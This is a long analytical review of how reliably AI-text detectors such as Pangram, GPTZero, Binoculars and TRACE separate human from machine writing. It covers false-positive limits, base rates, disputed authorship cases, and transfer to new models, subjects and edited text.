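| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0.1–0.35% |
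| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 100% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37% | 0.8–23% |
| Open detector | 95% | 0.5–1.8% | over 99% |

Jabarian and Imas call such a maximum a *policy cap*. The user decides how many false accusations are tolerable, then compares how many machine texts each detector misses within that limit. This makes detectors comparable even if a score of 0.5 means something different for each. Jabarian and Imas conclude that only Pangram, of the four detectors, could meet a cap of 0.5% without losing much of its ability to catch machine text. GPTZero had the same false positive rate, 0.71%, at every fixed threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so it could meet the cap only by flagging nothing.

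Originality.ai shows that a detector can rank texts almost perfectly and still classify them poorly if the threshold is wrong. On novel excerpts by Claude Opus 4, its AUC was 0.9999, but the average machine excerpt scored only 0.42 higher than the average human one. The best threshold for novels was about 0.003, and a threshold of 0.5 missed 37% of all the model's passages, including those from other genres. Pangram's best thresholds also varied widely, from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.0 for novels, but a threshold of 0.5 missed at most 2.7% of any one model's passages.

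Pangram made no errors on 1,992 human passages, which puts the upper limit on its false positive rate at 0.15%. The limit for restaurant reviews alone is 3%, because there were only 100 of them. Some of the novel excerpts may share an author, which would raise the overall limit.

A detector that just meets a cap on false flags in a test may exceed it on later texts. Under the 0.5% cap, Pangram wrongly flagged about ten of the 1,992 human passages, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.85%. Jabarian and Imas also tried a cap of 0.01%, but one false flag among 1,992 passages is already a rate of 0.05%, so a sample of this size can't show that any detector meets that cap.

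Shorter passages were harder to classify. On about 160 human passages of fewer than 50 words, with a threshold tuned to each kind of text, Pangram's false positive rate was zero for blogs and news, 1.9% for Amazon reviews and 2.5% for restaurant reviews. It missed 22% of short news passages by Claude Opus 4, but the published percentages imply that there were only nine such passages, of which it missed two. The sample of short human news was also small enough that zero false positives is compatible with a true rate of 28%. GPTZero missed four of the same nine machine passages, and Originality.ai returned no score for some of the short texts.

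Some features of the dataset may have made the task easier. The novels were published before 2000, and some excerpts have no full stops. A standard formula that estimates the years of schooling a reader needs, partly from sentence length, gave an average of 45 years for the human novels and 8 to 10 for the machine versions. One of the short passages by Claude Sonnet 4 in the paper is a refusal to write a joke, which should be easy to tell apart from a person's news item or blog post. These features can't explain Pangram's results on ordinary news and blogs, but they are a reason to give less weight to the results on novels.

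### How often is a flag right?

To judge a flagged text, a reader needs to know what share of flagged texts are machine-written. The false positive rate doesn't provide that share, which can be small even when the rate is low if most of the texts checked are human-written.

Take a detector that catches 98% of machine texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, and give it 10,000 texts.

| Share of texts that are machine-written | Machine texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Flags that are right |
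|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,900 | 50 | 99% |
| 5% | 490 | 95 | 84% |
| 1% | 98 | 99 | 50% |

The first row resembles a typical benchmark, with equal numbers of human and machine texts. In the last row, the detector is just as accurate on each class, but human texts outnumber machine texts 99 to 1, so half the texts it flags were written by people.

This is why the upper limit on the false positive rate matters. Suppose 1% of texts are machine-written and the detector catches 98% of them. At a false positive rate of 0.15%, the limit for Pangram in the test by Jabarian and Imas, 87% of flags would be correct. At 26%, the limit after a perfect score on ten human authors, fewer than 4% would be correct. The true false positive rate could be far below either limit, which would make flags more reliable, but a perfect score alone doesn't show that it is.

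Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, give an example for academic conferences. Out of 20,000 submissions, 1% break a rule, and a detector catches 80% of those, or 160. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 198 authors who followed the rule. With a rate of 5%, it flags 990, so about six in seven of the accused are innocent. (A looser threshold would usually catch more violators too, though never more than the 200 who exist.)

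When Pangram reports "100% AI", the figure is the share of the text that it flags as model-written, not the chance that the flag is right. Many people misread it as 100% confidence, according to deBoer in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*. A detector could label every sentence of an essay as machine-written, but with low confidence.

### Disputed accusations

Several writers faced public accusations of using AI in 2026. Hachette withdrew Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* after the *New York Times* presented what it called evidence that the book was AI-generated. According to the University of Liverpool's *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* (2026), Ballard has denied personally using AI to write it but has mentioned an acquaintance hired to work on the book. Another author, Falade, lost a $2 million book deal over similar accusations. Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses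 $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026) concludes there is no way to know whether AI wrote or helped write that book.

In a third case, the writer Jamir Nazir insists that "The Serpent in the Grove", a story entered for the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, is Nazir's own work. The literary magazine *Granta*, which had published the story online, asked Claude whether AI had generated it. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) reports that Claude said a human had almost certainly not written it unaided.

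These disputes don't contradict the near-zero error rates that Jabarian and Imas found. To measure an error rate, researchers need texts whose authorship they already know. In a dispute, outsiders don't know for certain who wrote the text, because a writer may deny using AI whether or not they used it. The text therefore can't count as either a success or a failure of the detector.

Disputes are also a poor guide to how often detectors go wrong, because correct verdicts on human texts rarely make the news. Pangram puts its own false positive rate at about one in 10,000. At that rate, a check of a million human texts would wrongly flag about 100, and all 100 writers could justifiably complain even though the detector was right about the other 999,900 texts.

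The cases also differ from the test. Jabarian and Imas tested Pangram on passages written entirely by humans or entirely by machines, but several people may have worked on a published novel, and any of them could have used a chatbot. A general chatbot's opinion of a story, like the one *Granta* obtained, has its own error rate, which a test of Pangram doesn't measure.

A low average error rate can't settle an individual case either. A book that readers already suspected is more likely than a random book to be machine-written, so a detector's flag on it is more convincing. But readers and detectors may be reacting to the same polished style, in which case the flag adds less than independent evidence would. Plagiarism Today advises authors to keep their notes, drafts and edits, which can show how a book was written in a way the finished text can't.

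### Does the evidence fit the rule?

Even correctly identifying who wrote a text may not show that anyone broke a rule. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia argue that academic publishers need to know whether an author or reviewer used AI in a way the publisher's rules forbid, and that detectors don't test for this. Many rules allow AI for some purposes. NeurIPS, for example, lets authors use it to edit their language without mentioning it, while ICLR, another large conference, requires them to declare any use.

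Suppose one reviewer writes a full review of a paper and has a model correct the English. Another pastes the confidential paper into a public chatbot to help understand it, then writes the review alone. Most conferences allow the first use and forbid the second, yet a detector is more likely to flag the first.

Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia would therefore give the detector the rule as well as the text. It would compare two explanations, that the text was produced in a way the rule permits or in a way it prohibits. Its report would give the strength of the evidence, the kinds of text used to set the threshold and any missing information. The organisation would decide in advance how many false accusations it could tolerate, and the accused person would see the report and could challenge it.

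The study of peer reviews allows a partial test of this argument. Its researchers took human reviews from 2017 or earlier, had models polish some of them, and had models write new ones from scratch. On the harder part of the dataset, which used more models and prompts, Pangram labelled 98.3% of the fully generated reviews "AI", along with 3.1% of the polished reviews and none of the untouched human ones.

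What counts as an error depends on the conference's rule. If the conference allows AI polishing, that 3.1% is the false positive rate for reviewers who use it. If it bans all AI, the polished reviews are violations, and Pangram misses the 74.7% of them that it labels "Human". GPTZero labels a similar 3.4% of the polished reviews "AI", but misses only 10.5% under a total ban because it labels most of them "Mixed".

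The rule also affects how often an "AI" label is correct. Suppose models wrote 5% of reviews and people wrote the rest. Judging by this test, nearly every "AI" label from Pangram would be correct if nobody polished their review, but only 62% would be if everyone did. With 75,000 reviews, about the number at NeurIPS in 2025, a false positive rate of 3% would mean more than 2,000 human-written reviews wrongly labeled "AI".

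These results support Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia's main point, but not their stronger claim that a more accurate detector would bring publishers no closer to the answer they need. Pangram is about 32 times as likely to label a fully generated review "AI" as a polished one. Under a rule that allows polishing but forbids generation, an "AI" label is therefore strong evidence of a violation, and it would be stronger if the detector made fewer mistakes on polished reviews. Better detection wouldn't help with the confidential paper pasted into a chatbot, because the reviewer wrote every word of the review.

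Other cases depend on how precisely an organisation words its rule. When models expanded a human reviewer's main points into a full review, Pangram labelled 92.6% of the results "AI". The study classifies these reviews as violations of a polishing-only rule. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia consider this practice a grey area, because the judgments may still be the reviewer's own. More test data can't resolve that disagreement.

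Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia want detectors to be able to return "insufficient evidence" when the evidence is weak. Janga and Zhan built a simple version, which withholds all verdicts at a given text length if the detector catches too few machine texts of that length. When they required a detector to catch at least half of the machine texts while wrongly flagging about 5% of human texts, only Binoculars at 200 tokens qualified. With the requirement at 80%, no detector qualified at any length they tested.

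Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia also suggest collecting evidence about how people worked, such as declarations of AI use, drafts and records from approved tools. A complete record could prove a violation without statistical inference. They expect such evidence to separate permitted from prohibited use much better than the text alone, but they have not tested this hypothesis. A conference that recorded every reviewer's keystrokes might catch more violations, but it would also have to monitor the many reviewers who followed the rules.

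## Does the split hold for new models, new subjects and edited text?

The split holds only in part. A detector that makes almost no errors on data like its training data will often still catch text by closely related models, but it may miss most of the text by less similar ones. Detectors also tend to score lower on new subjects, although few experiments have changed only the subject. Lightly edited text is even harder to classify, partly because whether it counts as machine writing depends on the definition.

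### Text by newer models

Two large benchmarks from 2024, RAID and M4GT-Bench, tested detectors on unfamiliar models and kinds of text, and the detectors' scores fell. On RAID, Binoculars and classifiers built on RoBERTa held up best. Binoculars and the RoBERTa classifiers now perform very differently from each other on text from newer models.

In the University of Waterloo thesis *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection*, David (2026) tested both on text by four OpenAI and four Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo (March 2023) to Claude 4 Sonnet (May 2025). The human texts were Reddit stories, scientific articles and, for the OpenAI models only, BBC news. Each model wrote a counterpart of similar length from the title, prompt or summary of a human text. David standardised the spacing and removed leftover opening phrases so the detectors could not rely on those cues.

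With thresholds set to flag 1% of human texts, Binoculars caught 62% of GPT-3.5's scientific articles but none of those by GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or o4-mini. In creative writing, it caught 99% of GPT-3.5's texts, 81% of Claude 4 Sonnet's and 30% of o4-mini's. RoBERTa classifiers, each trained on one model's texts, caught 95–100% of new texts by that model in every subject.

The near-zero detection rates exaggerate how much the machine texts changed. On news by GPT-4o, Binoculars caught only 1% of the texts but had an AUC of 0.97. If human and machine scores formed bell curves of equal width, that AUC would correspond to a detection rate of about 63%. A few human articles probably had extremely machine-like scores, which pushed the threshold beyond almost all the machine texts. The set had about 2,000 human articles, so about 20 with such scores would be enough.

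David then tested each RoBERTa classifier on text by other models from the same company. The table shows the share of machine texts caught for some of the pairs, again at a false positive rate of 1% and averaged over ten training runs.

| Older model | Newer model | Trained on older, tested on newer | Trained on newer, tested on older |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | 92% | 89% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4.1 | 57% | 65% |
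| GPT-3.5 | o4-mini | 22% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | o4-mini | 53% | 76% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69% | 58% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Claude 4 Sonnet | 58% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet | 85% | 87% |

David concludes that detectors trained on newer models generally work better on older ones than the reverse. In the OpenAI results, this asymmetry comes mostly from o4-mini. The classifier trained on o4-mini detected 96% of GPT-4.1's texts, while the one trained on GPT-4.1 detected only 75% of o4-mini's. Age can't explain that gap, because the two models came out in the same month.

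The Anthropic results partly show the opposite pattern. The classifier trained on Claude 3 Opus, the oldest of the four models, did better on each newer model than that model's classifier did on Claude 3 Opus. Transfer can therefore work better in one direction without consistently favouring newer training data. The GPT-3.5 classifier did well on GPT-4o and badly on o4-mini, so how similarly two models write seems to matter more than which is newer. Text by base models is a more extreme case, and commercial detectors mostly miss it.

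One remedy is to train a detector on text from many models at once. David built such a detector on a version of DeBERTa and aimed for a false positive rate of 0.1%. The results depended heavily on the random seed. Three training runs caught 8%, 16% and 90% of GPT-4o's texts, although GPT-4o was in the training data. David also searched for the looser thresholds at which the detector caught 90% of the machine texts. At those thresholds, the average false positive rate was 0.5–0.6% for each of the eight models, but a user with unlabelled texts could not find them this way.

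### Two rounds of a detection competition

PAN, a yearly series of text forensics competitions, provides a more encouraging result on new models. *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a yes-or-no task on essays, news and 19th-century fiction, with machine texts by 14 models. The organisers kept all text by OpenAI's o1 out of the training data because the word-frequency classifiers in *The Two Paradigms of LLM Detection* had struggled with it.

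This time o1 posed no particular problem, even for a classifier of the same design. Bevendorff and colleagues suggest that training texts by GPT-4.5 may have helped, or that 300 texts by o1 were too few to reveal the difficulty. If the first explanation is right, the detectors had already been trained on a style like o1's.

The winning system averaged 0.989 across five measures, including AUC and F1. It wrongly flagged 0.6% of human texts and missed 1.8% of machine texts. The runner-up averaged 0.929. High scores during development were a poor guide to the final test. Voznyuk, Gritsai and Grabovoy (2025), in *Team Advacheck at PAN*, report an average of 0.9995 on the validation data the organisers supplied for pre-competition checks, but the team scored 0.924 on the hidden test. That test combined several changes, including texts altered to avoid detection, so the drop can't be attributed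 to any one of them.

The 2026 round was harder. PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026) says the organisers told models to imitate a particular human author, and warns of surprises in the test such as new models. Condrey (2026), in *Writerslogic at PAN 2026*, reports that one system scored 0.979 on the 2025 test but 0.891 on the 2026 test. It came seventh, so some other systems did better. The 2026 data also reused news texts from the previous year, so for a system trained on those texts, the 2025 test may have been unusually similar to its training data.

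### New subjects and new writers

Changing the subject alone is hard, because a different dataset usually comes with different models too. Baidya and colleagues tested detectors on HC3 and ELI5, two collections of answers to questions. ChatGPT wrote the machine answers in HC3, and Mistral-7B wrote those in ELI5. All five fine-tuned relatives of BERT had an AUC of at least 0.994 on new texts from the collection they had trained on, and a classifier using features of style did about as well. Methods based on perplexity reached about 0.91 once low perplexity counted as the sign of a machine. The best result from asking a chatbot was 0.909, with GPT-4o mini on ELI5.

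Each fine-tuned classifier did worse on the other collection. The subject hardly changed for most of the texts, since 69% of HC3's question-and-answer pairs come from the same Reddit forum as ELI5, so the change of model probably explains more of the drop. Baidya and colleagues also capped Mistral's answers at 150 tokens, so some may break off in mid-sentence. That would give a classifier trained on them a cue that ChatGPT's answers lack.

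They also tested the detectors on five other open models: TinyLlama, two sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 13B. No detector worked reliably across both models and subjects. All five are small by current standards, so the test provides little evidence about the leading chatbots of 2026.

The subject changed much more in a second PAN task that Condrey entered, which was to decide whether a person or a model had written the solution to a problem. All the training solutions were in mathematics, but 84% of the test solutions were in other subjects, mainly business. A classifier with 30 features had a macro-F1 of 0.886 on new mathematics solutions and 0.690 on the test. (The paper's introduction gives 0.97 for the first figure.)

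Condrey traced the problem to features that were useful in training but absent or much rarer in the test. One recorded whether a solution contained the heading "Final Answer", which the model DeepSeek-R1 habitually adds. The heading appeared in 93.6% of training cases and no test cases. Another recorded whether the answer was in a box, as is common in mathematics, and its rate fell from 99% to 29%. Because the "Final Answer" heading is characteristic of one model, its disappearance could reflect a change of model as well as subject.

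Condrey argues that detectors should instead measure how a text uses vocabulary, for example how many of its words occur only once. A detector can calculate such features for a text on any subject. But adding them raised the validation score by 0.172 and the test score by only 0.009. The values that separate human from model writing in mathematics may not do so in business.

The highest score among nine teams, 0.85, went to a system that relied mainly on chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each judged every solution, and the feature classifier decided when they disagreed. The chatbots had not learned from the mathematics examples, so they could not pick up shortcuts from them. They still misjudged some of the same solutions, usually by calling short human-written ones machine-written.

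Training a detector on a wider range of text also seems to help. McGovern et al. and Zeng et al. trained their detectors on far more varied data than a set of mathematics solutions, and those detectors worked well on new kinds of text.

The 2025 PAN competition offers two small tests on new human writers. In one, the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 15% of 22 human texts on unfamiliar topics. Bevendorff and colleagues attribute this in one passage to the change of topic, and in another entirely to two texts, an excerpt from the Maastricht Treaty and an introduction to language models. But two texts out of 22 would account for a rate of at most 9%. The new topics seem to have made little difference, since the 24 systems wrongly flagged about 13% of human texts on average across all the test data. That average was largely due to one system that flagged every human text and another that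 flagged 73%.

In the other test, the detectors were no more likely to misclassify 72 essays by people who had tried to disguise their usual style as machine text. This suggests that disguising one's style doesn't make a person write like a model, at least when they aren't trying to.

### Human writing from later years

In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues tested Pangram and GPTZero on 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Of these, 306 date from 2013–2015, before chatbots were available, and 336 from 2023–2025. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the newest generator named in any of these studies, produced three versions of each abstract. The table shows the share of texts each detector flagged at a threshold of 0.5.

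| Text | Pangram, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0% | 14.9% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Reworded by Gemini | 64.4% | 80.1% | 37.6% | 48.5% |
| Reworded by Gemini, which also had the article | 80.1% | 82.1% | 45.4% | 51.2% |
| Written by Gemini from the article | 97.4% | 97.3% | 84.3% | 85.1% |

Neither detector flagged any of the older originals, which puts the upper limit on their false positive rates for such abstracts at about 1%. Flags on recent originals aren't necessarily errors, because some authors may have used a chatbot.

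Pangram flagged 26.6% of recent theology abstracts and 2.1% of recent chemistry abstracts. Its better detection of machine wording in theology could explain only a small part of this nearly thirteenfold gap, since it caught 92% of the recent reworded abstracts in theology and 74% in chemistry. Either theologians used chatbots much more than chemists did, or recent theology contains more human prose that resembles a model's.

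Karr and colleagues found that texts with more long words and academic vocabulary tended to get higher machine scores, which fits the second explanation. However, they calculated this on originals and machine versions together, so it doesn't show that such words cause detectors to misclassify human writing. Pangram also flagged none of the 74 older theology abstracts. If the recent flags are errors, theologians' prose must have become more like machine writing within about ten years. Some people may have picked up habits from chatbots, but testing this would require recent abstracts whose authors certainly did not use one.

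### Edited and mixed text

Detectors were less consistent on abstracts that Gemini had only reworded. Pangram flagged most of them and GPTZero fewer than half. Their scores still separated the reworded abstracts well from the originals, with an AUC on the older abstracts of 0.98 for Pangram and 0.92 for GPTZero. Rewording left clear traces, but many texts scored below the threshold for being flagged.

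Karr and colleagues describe these edits as light and treat them as a stand-in for the help that many institutions allow. But they told Gemini to do more than correct grammar. It had to make at least some changes, improve the prose and make it sound more human. The flags are therefore correct that a model shaped the wording, but it would be wrong to take them as evidence that the ideas didn't come from a person.

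Other polished texts have given very different results. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Pangram labelled most polished peer reviews "Human". The two studies differed in the kind of text, the prompts and how they counted a flag, so neither gives a general detection rate for polished writing. Rewriting text to avoid detection lowered the rates further in both the abstracts study and the PAN competition.

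The 2025 PAN competition also had a task on shared authorship, with six possible answers:

- a person wrote the whole text
- a person wrote it and a model polished it
- a model wrote it and a model then made it look more human
- a person began it and a model continued it
- human and machine passages alternate
- a model wrote it and a person edited it

The best entry had a macro-F1 of 0.65, compared with 0.48 for the organisers' baseline, a fine-tuned RoBERTa. The same team also won the yes-or-no task with an average of 0.989, so a lack of skill does not explain the 0.65.

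The gap between the two scores still overstates how much harder it is to recognise mixed text. Guessing among six categories gives a much lower score than guessing between two. Only 0.5% of the training examples were machine texts that a person had edited, yet that category counted for a sixth of the score. The test also drew on different datasets from the training data, and the RoBERTa baseline had scored 0.61 before that change. Five of the six categories involve a model, so confusing one of those five with another would not matter to a reader who only wants to know whether a model was involved. The 2026 detection task went back to two categories, so it provides no newer figures for the mixed ones.

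### A flaw in the benchmark or a local difference?

When a detector fails on new material, the original split may have been an artefact of the benchmark, such as wrapped lines in only one class. Or it may have reflected a real difference in writing that holds only for the models and people in the test.

Changing only the generator helps to distinguish these explanations. In David's OpenAI experiments, the sources of the human texts and the clean-up were the same whichever model wrote the machine texts. If the GPT-3.5 classifier had relied on a flaw that all the machine texts shared, it would have caught o4-mini's texts too. It missed 78% of them, so it must have relied largely on something specific to GPT-3.5 or closely related models.

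Successful transfer to a new model is weaker evidence than it seems. A classifier trained on GPT-3.5 caught 92% of GPT-4o's texts, which could be because the two models write alike or because both sets of machine texts share a flaw. Adding any number of models to a faulty benchmark can't rule out the second explanation.

The more decisive test is to keep the models and replace the benchmark. Researchers would collect new texts from the same models and similar people, give both the same task, prepare the texts in the same way, and run the original detector without retraining it. If the split was an artefact of the original benchmark, the score should fall sharply even with the same models. If the difference was real but did not extend to all models, writers and subjects, the score should stay high on these texts and fall only as those become less like the original ones.

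Retraining is less informative, because a retrained detector may learn a new flaw in the new data. It is more convincing when the researchers have removed the likely flaws first. David's classifiers caught nearly all the text from the models they were trained on even after the spacing had been standardised, which suggests a real difference specific to those models. The arXiv abstracts with wrapped lines point instead to a flaw in the data, although some of the difference there was real too. A perfect score can come from a moderate difference in writing combined with a flaw in the data.

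### An order of tests

Testers can find out where a perfect score stops holding by changing one thing at a time, such as the model, the subject or the amount of editing. Before the first test, they should fix the detector and its threshold and write down which error rates would count as failure. Moving the threshold after each result would hide the errors that users would face. Calculating the AUC at every step is still useful, because it helps show whether errors come from a misplaced threshold or from human and LLM scores that have begun to overlap.

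1. Unseen generators. Keep the human texts and add machine texts by models that played no part in training, beginning with close relatives and moving on to other developers' models. The false positive rate can't change, so any new errors are machine texts that the detector missed. Report each model separately, because an average could hide a result like the 22% for o4-mini.

2. Unseen human writers. Keep the machine texts and bring in new people writing on the same subjects. Now only the false positive rate can change. The number of people matters more than the number of texts.

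3. Unseen subjects. Give the same models and similar writers a new subject. Both classes have to change together, or the detector may separate them by subject. Include narrower tasks such as summaries.

4. Later dates. Collect new writing by people and models after the detector is finished. The human texts need a known origin, for example from supervised sessions, because otherwise nobody can tell whether flags like those on the recent theology abstracts are mistakes.

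5. Realistic mixed text. Decide first whether a human draft that a model has polished should count as human or machine, then test several amounts of editing and report each one. This test comes last because its errors are the hardest to interpret. If the detector already fails on unedited text by a new model, a miss on a text that the same model polished could be due to either the model or the editing.

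## What did the perfect score on book-length texts measure?

The perfect score measured how reliably TRACE, a method based only on machine-written books, avoids matching a human-written book to any of them. This is a narrower task than telling human writing from machine writing. Shetty and colleagues built TRACE to identify which model wrote a book, then also tested it on human-written books, and it rejected every one. It may have rejected them because people wrote them, but they also differed from the machine-written books in other ways, probably in age and possibly in file layout.

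### Ten models and 325 books

The dataset, GhostWriteBench, contains 325 books by ten models, including GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Qwen3. Each model wrote 24 to 42 books. The average length is about 49,000 words, but the average ranges from 20,500 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 88,100 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Generating them all cost about $530.

For each book, a model first received a genre, a century and six passages from similar Project Gutenberg books, and produced an outline. It then wrote the book one segment at a time. For each new segment, it received the outline, the previous segment and a summary of the story so far. A book by Gemini 2.5 Flash took about nine steps on average, and one by Gemini 2.5 Pro took about 46.

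Shetty and colleagues set the temperature to 1 and did not restrict sampling to a shortlist of likely tokens, so even very unlikely tokens could be chosen. Excluding unlikely tokens makes much machine text too predictable, but that should not have affected these books.

The main experiments tested attribution. TRACE had either 10 to 35 reference books by a given model or only three to five. Some test books were in genres missing from their model's references, and others came from a model with no references.

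### From a book to a map

The entropy version of TRACE works as follows:

1. GPT-2 goes through the book and calculates its entropy at each token, which is how uncertain it is about what comes next.
2. The program pairs each entropy with the one after it and plots the pair as a dot. The earlier value gives the horizontal position and the later value the vertical one.
3. It places a small, smooth hump on every dot, adds the humps together and records the height at 2,500 points on a 50-by-50 grid. The result is a density map, highest where the dots are most crowded. This map is the book's fingerprint.
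4. It stores one map for each reference book.
5. It maps a new book in the same way and finds the most similar stored map. The model that wrote that reference book is the answer.
6. If even the best match is not similar enough, the answer is "none of these".

Suppose GPT-2's entropy after each of the first five words of "She drank tea from a jar" is 7, 5, 4, 2 and 1.7 bits. Pairing each of these invented values with the next gives four dots, at (7, 5), (5, 4), (4, 2) and (2, 1.7). A whole book gives tens of thousands of dots.

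The pairs preserve information that an average would lose. In one text, the entropy might alternate between 1 and 5, while in another it might stay at 1 for the first half and at 5 for the second. Both average 3, but their maps hardly overlap, because the dots of the alternating text lie at (1, 5) and (5, 1), while nearly all those of the other text lie at (1, 1) and (5, 5).

Shetty and colleagues used two measures to compare maps. The Jensen–Shannon distance compares them as probability distributions and runs from 0 for identical maps to 1 for maps with no overlap. The other, *norm-mean*, compares them as landscapes. It is the average, over all grid points, of the angle between the directions the two surfaces face.

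A rank version uses the rank of the word the author chose instead of the entropy. Because ranks can run into the tens of thousands, the program first sorts them into at most 50 groups.

The threshold for "none of these" came from two extra books per model and no human books, so nobody could have tuned the method to the human books in the test.

### Perfect on people, middling on new models

To test human writing, Shetty and colleagues took Gutenberg books by ten human authors at random. To test unseen models, they removed one model at a time from the references and tried to match its books to the other nine. In both tests the right answer was always "none of these". The table shows the average scores, which are forms of F1.

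| Method | Books by unseen models | Books by unseen people |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE, entropy with Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| TRACE, entropy with norm-mean | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| N-gram classifier | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| DeTeCtive | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| TRACE, rank | 0.19 | 0.11 |

The N-gram classifier uses short sequences of characters and parts of speech, along with summary statistics. DeTeCtive is a neural detector that learns to place texts by the same author close together.

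The perfect score depends on what a method measures. TRACE's two entropy versions matched none of the human books to a language model, but its rank version, with the same GPT-2 and the same books, matched most of them to one. DeTeCtive did worse on human writing than on text from unseen models.

Part of the difference may come from the thresholds. In another test, Shetty and colleagues mixed equal numbers of books by known and unseen models and measured how well each method ranked them, without a threshold. The entropy versions had an AUC of 0.92 and the N-gram classifier had 0.90. The N-gram classifier scored far lower in the table, evidently because its threshold accepted too many books by unseen models. With a stricter threshold, it might also have separated the human books well, but Shetty and colleagues report no AUC for those. The rank version was worse even without a threshold, with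 an AUC of 0.72.

The score was perfect on all three random splits of the data. The splits changed which models had many reference books and which had few, but added no human authors. The sample is still ten people, so the false positive rate could be as high as 26%.

### "None of these" is a different answer from "human"

Shetty and colleagues suggest that TRACE could also be used to tell machine text from human text. The simplest rule would be to call a book machine-written if it matches a known model and human-written if it matches nothing. They did not score this rule, but some of its consequences follow from how they set up the test.

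In the attribution test, a method succeeds when it rejects a book by an unseen model. The detection rule would then label that machine-written book "human", so a method that is better at rejecting unseen models is worse at detecting machine-written text.

The size of the problem depends on how many books by unseen models TRACE rejected. Shetty and colleagues give F1 scores instead of counts. If those scores reflect only the "none of these" class, the entropy versions rejected very roughly 40% of those books, judging by the figures for the ten models. The table applies that rate to 100 human books and 100 books by unseen models.

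| Method | Human books called machine | Machine books called human |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy version of TRACE, roughly | 0 | 40 |
| Perfect open-set rejection | 0 | 100 |
| No rejection at all | 100 | 0 |

A method with flawless open-set rejection would score 1.00 on the human books and miss every machine book, and so would a program that answered "none of these" to everything. The score of 1.00 therefore doesn't measure the miss rate.

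TRACE is better than such a program because it can recognise text from models for which it has reference books. With many reference books and familiar genres, norm-mean reached a macro-F1 of 0.96 in attribution. Removing the threshold didn't change that score, so the threshold probably rejected very few of these books. Used as a detector, TRACE would probably flag nearly all of them.

The method would be less reliable with few references or new genres. With three to five references per model, the Jensen–Shannon version scored 0.23 on new genres with the threshold and 0.34 without it. For some books, the nearest match was correct but fell short of the threshold, so the detection rule would call those books human.

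The results for individual models give another reason for caution. The Jensen–Shannon version scored 0.99 on DeepSeek's books and 0.98 on Claude Sonnet's when each was missing from the references, so these two models were almost as easy to reject as people. It scored 0.17 on Qwen3-Max, which has a close relative among the references, much as the closest-pair argument predicts. But a close relative can't be the only cause of low scores, since GLM-4.6 scored only 0.31 without one.

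The entropy maps of human books match none of the references, but neither does the map of a Claude Sonnet book if the references include no other Claude book. To show that human writing has its own character, one would have to show that human maps resemble one another, or at least that they lie further from all the models' maps than the models' maps lie from each other. Shetty and colleagues describe the human fingerprints as very different from the models' and show examples that look different, but they don't report distances.

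### Average predictability does not explain the result

A simple explanation for the perfect score would be that the human books were much less predictable to GPT-2 than the machine books. Baidya and colleagues found that the median perplexity of machine text in question-and-answer collections was 0.24 to 0.45 times that of human text.

The gap is much smaller in the English books. Using a larger version of GPT-2, Shetty and colleagues measured an average perplexity of 31.4 for 100 random human books. The models' averages ranged from 18.9 for Claude Sonnet to 40.6 for GPT-4.1, or 0.60 to 1.29 times the human average. The books by GPT-5.1 and GLM-4.6 were also slightly less predictable than the human books. No single perplexity threshold could separate the human average from all ten models' averages.

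Human books also fell within the models' range on two other measures, the variety of four-word sequences and how far a program can compress the text. Human books repeated phrases from one book to another slightly more than any model's books did, though they were also longer than most models' books, which gives phrases more chances to recur.

The overlap may be particular to English. *MultiGhostBench* (Greco, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to 928 books by five models in six languages. For three of the languages, it compared the machine-written books with 100 human-written books from Project Gutenberg, using the multilingual model mGPT to calculate perplexity.

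| Language | Human average | Range of the models' averages |
|---|---|---|
| English, from GhostWriteBench | 31.4 | 18.9–40.6 |
| Italian | 30.1 | 15.0–19.0 |
| Spanish | 30.0 | 16.7–20.9 |
| German | 39.6 | 16.5–23.9 |

In Italian, Spanish and German, books by people were on average less predictable than those by every model, so an ordinary perplexity detector might do quite well on them. Greco and colleagues also give an English comparison, but all five of their figures for human books are identical to those in GhostWriteBench, even though they name a different model for calculating perplexity. The English figure therefore can't count as an independent measurement.

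Even books with equal perplexity can differ in average entropy. Shetty and colleagues tested a method based on average entropy on attribution, where it did badly, but did not report its score on the human books. It is therefore unclear whether TRACE needed its map of transitions to separate people from models, or whether average entropy alone would have been enough.

### What else differed between the human and machine books

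All ten models wrote with the same prompts, in the same stages, and their books went through the same cleaning. Shetty and colleagues say this prevents any bias from the writing process, which is true when they compare one model with another. But when they compare models with people, the shared process is itself a difference between the two groups.

A confound could affect TRACE's results even though TRACE did not learn from human books and so can't have learned the confound from them, as a trained classifier might. TRACE rejects any book that differs enough from its references, whatever the cause. If an oddity in the human files changed the pattern of entropies enough, TRACE would reject those files.

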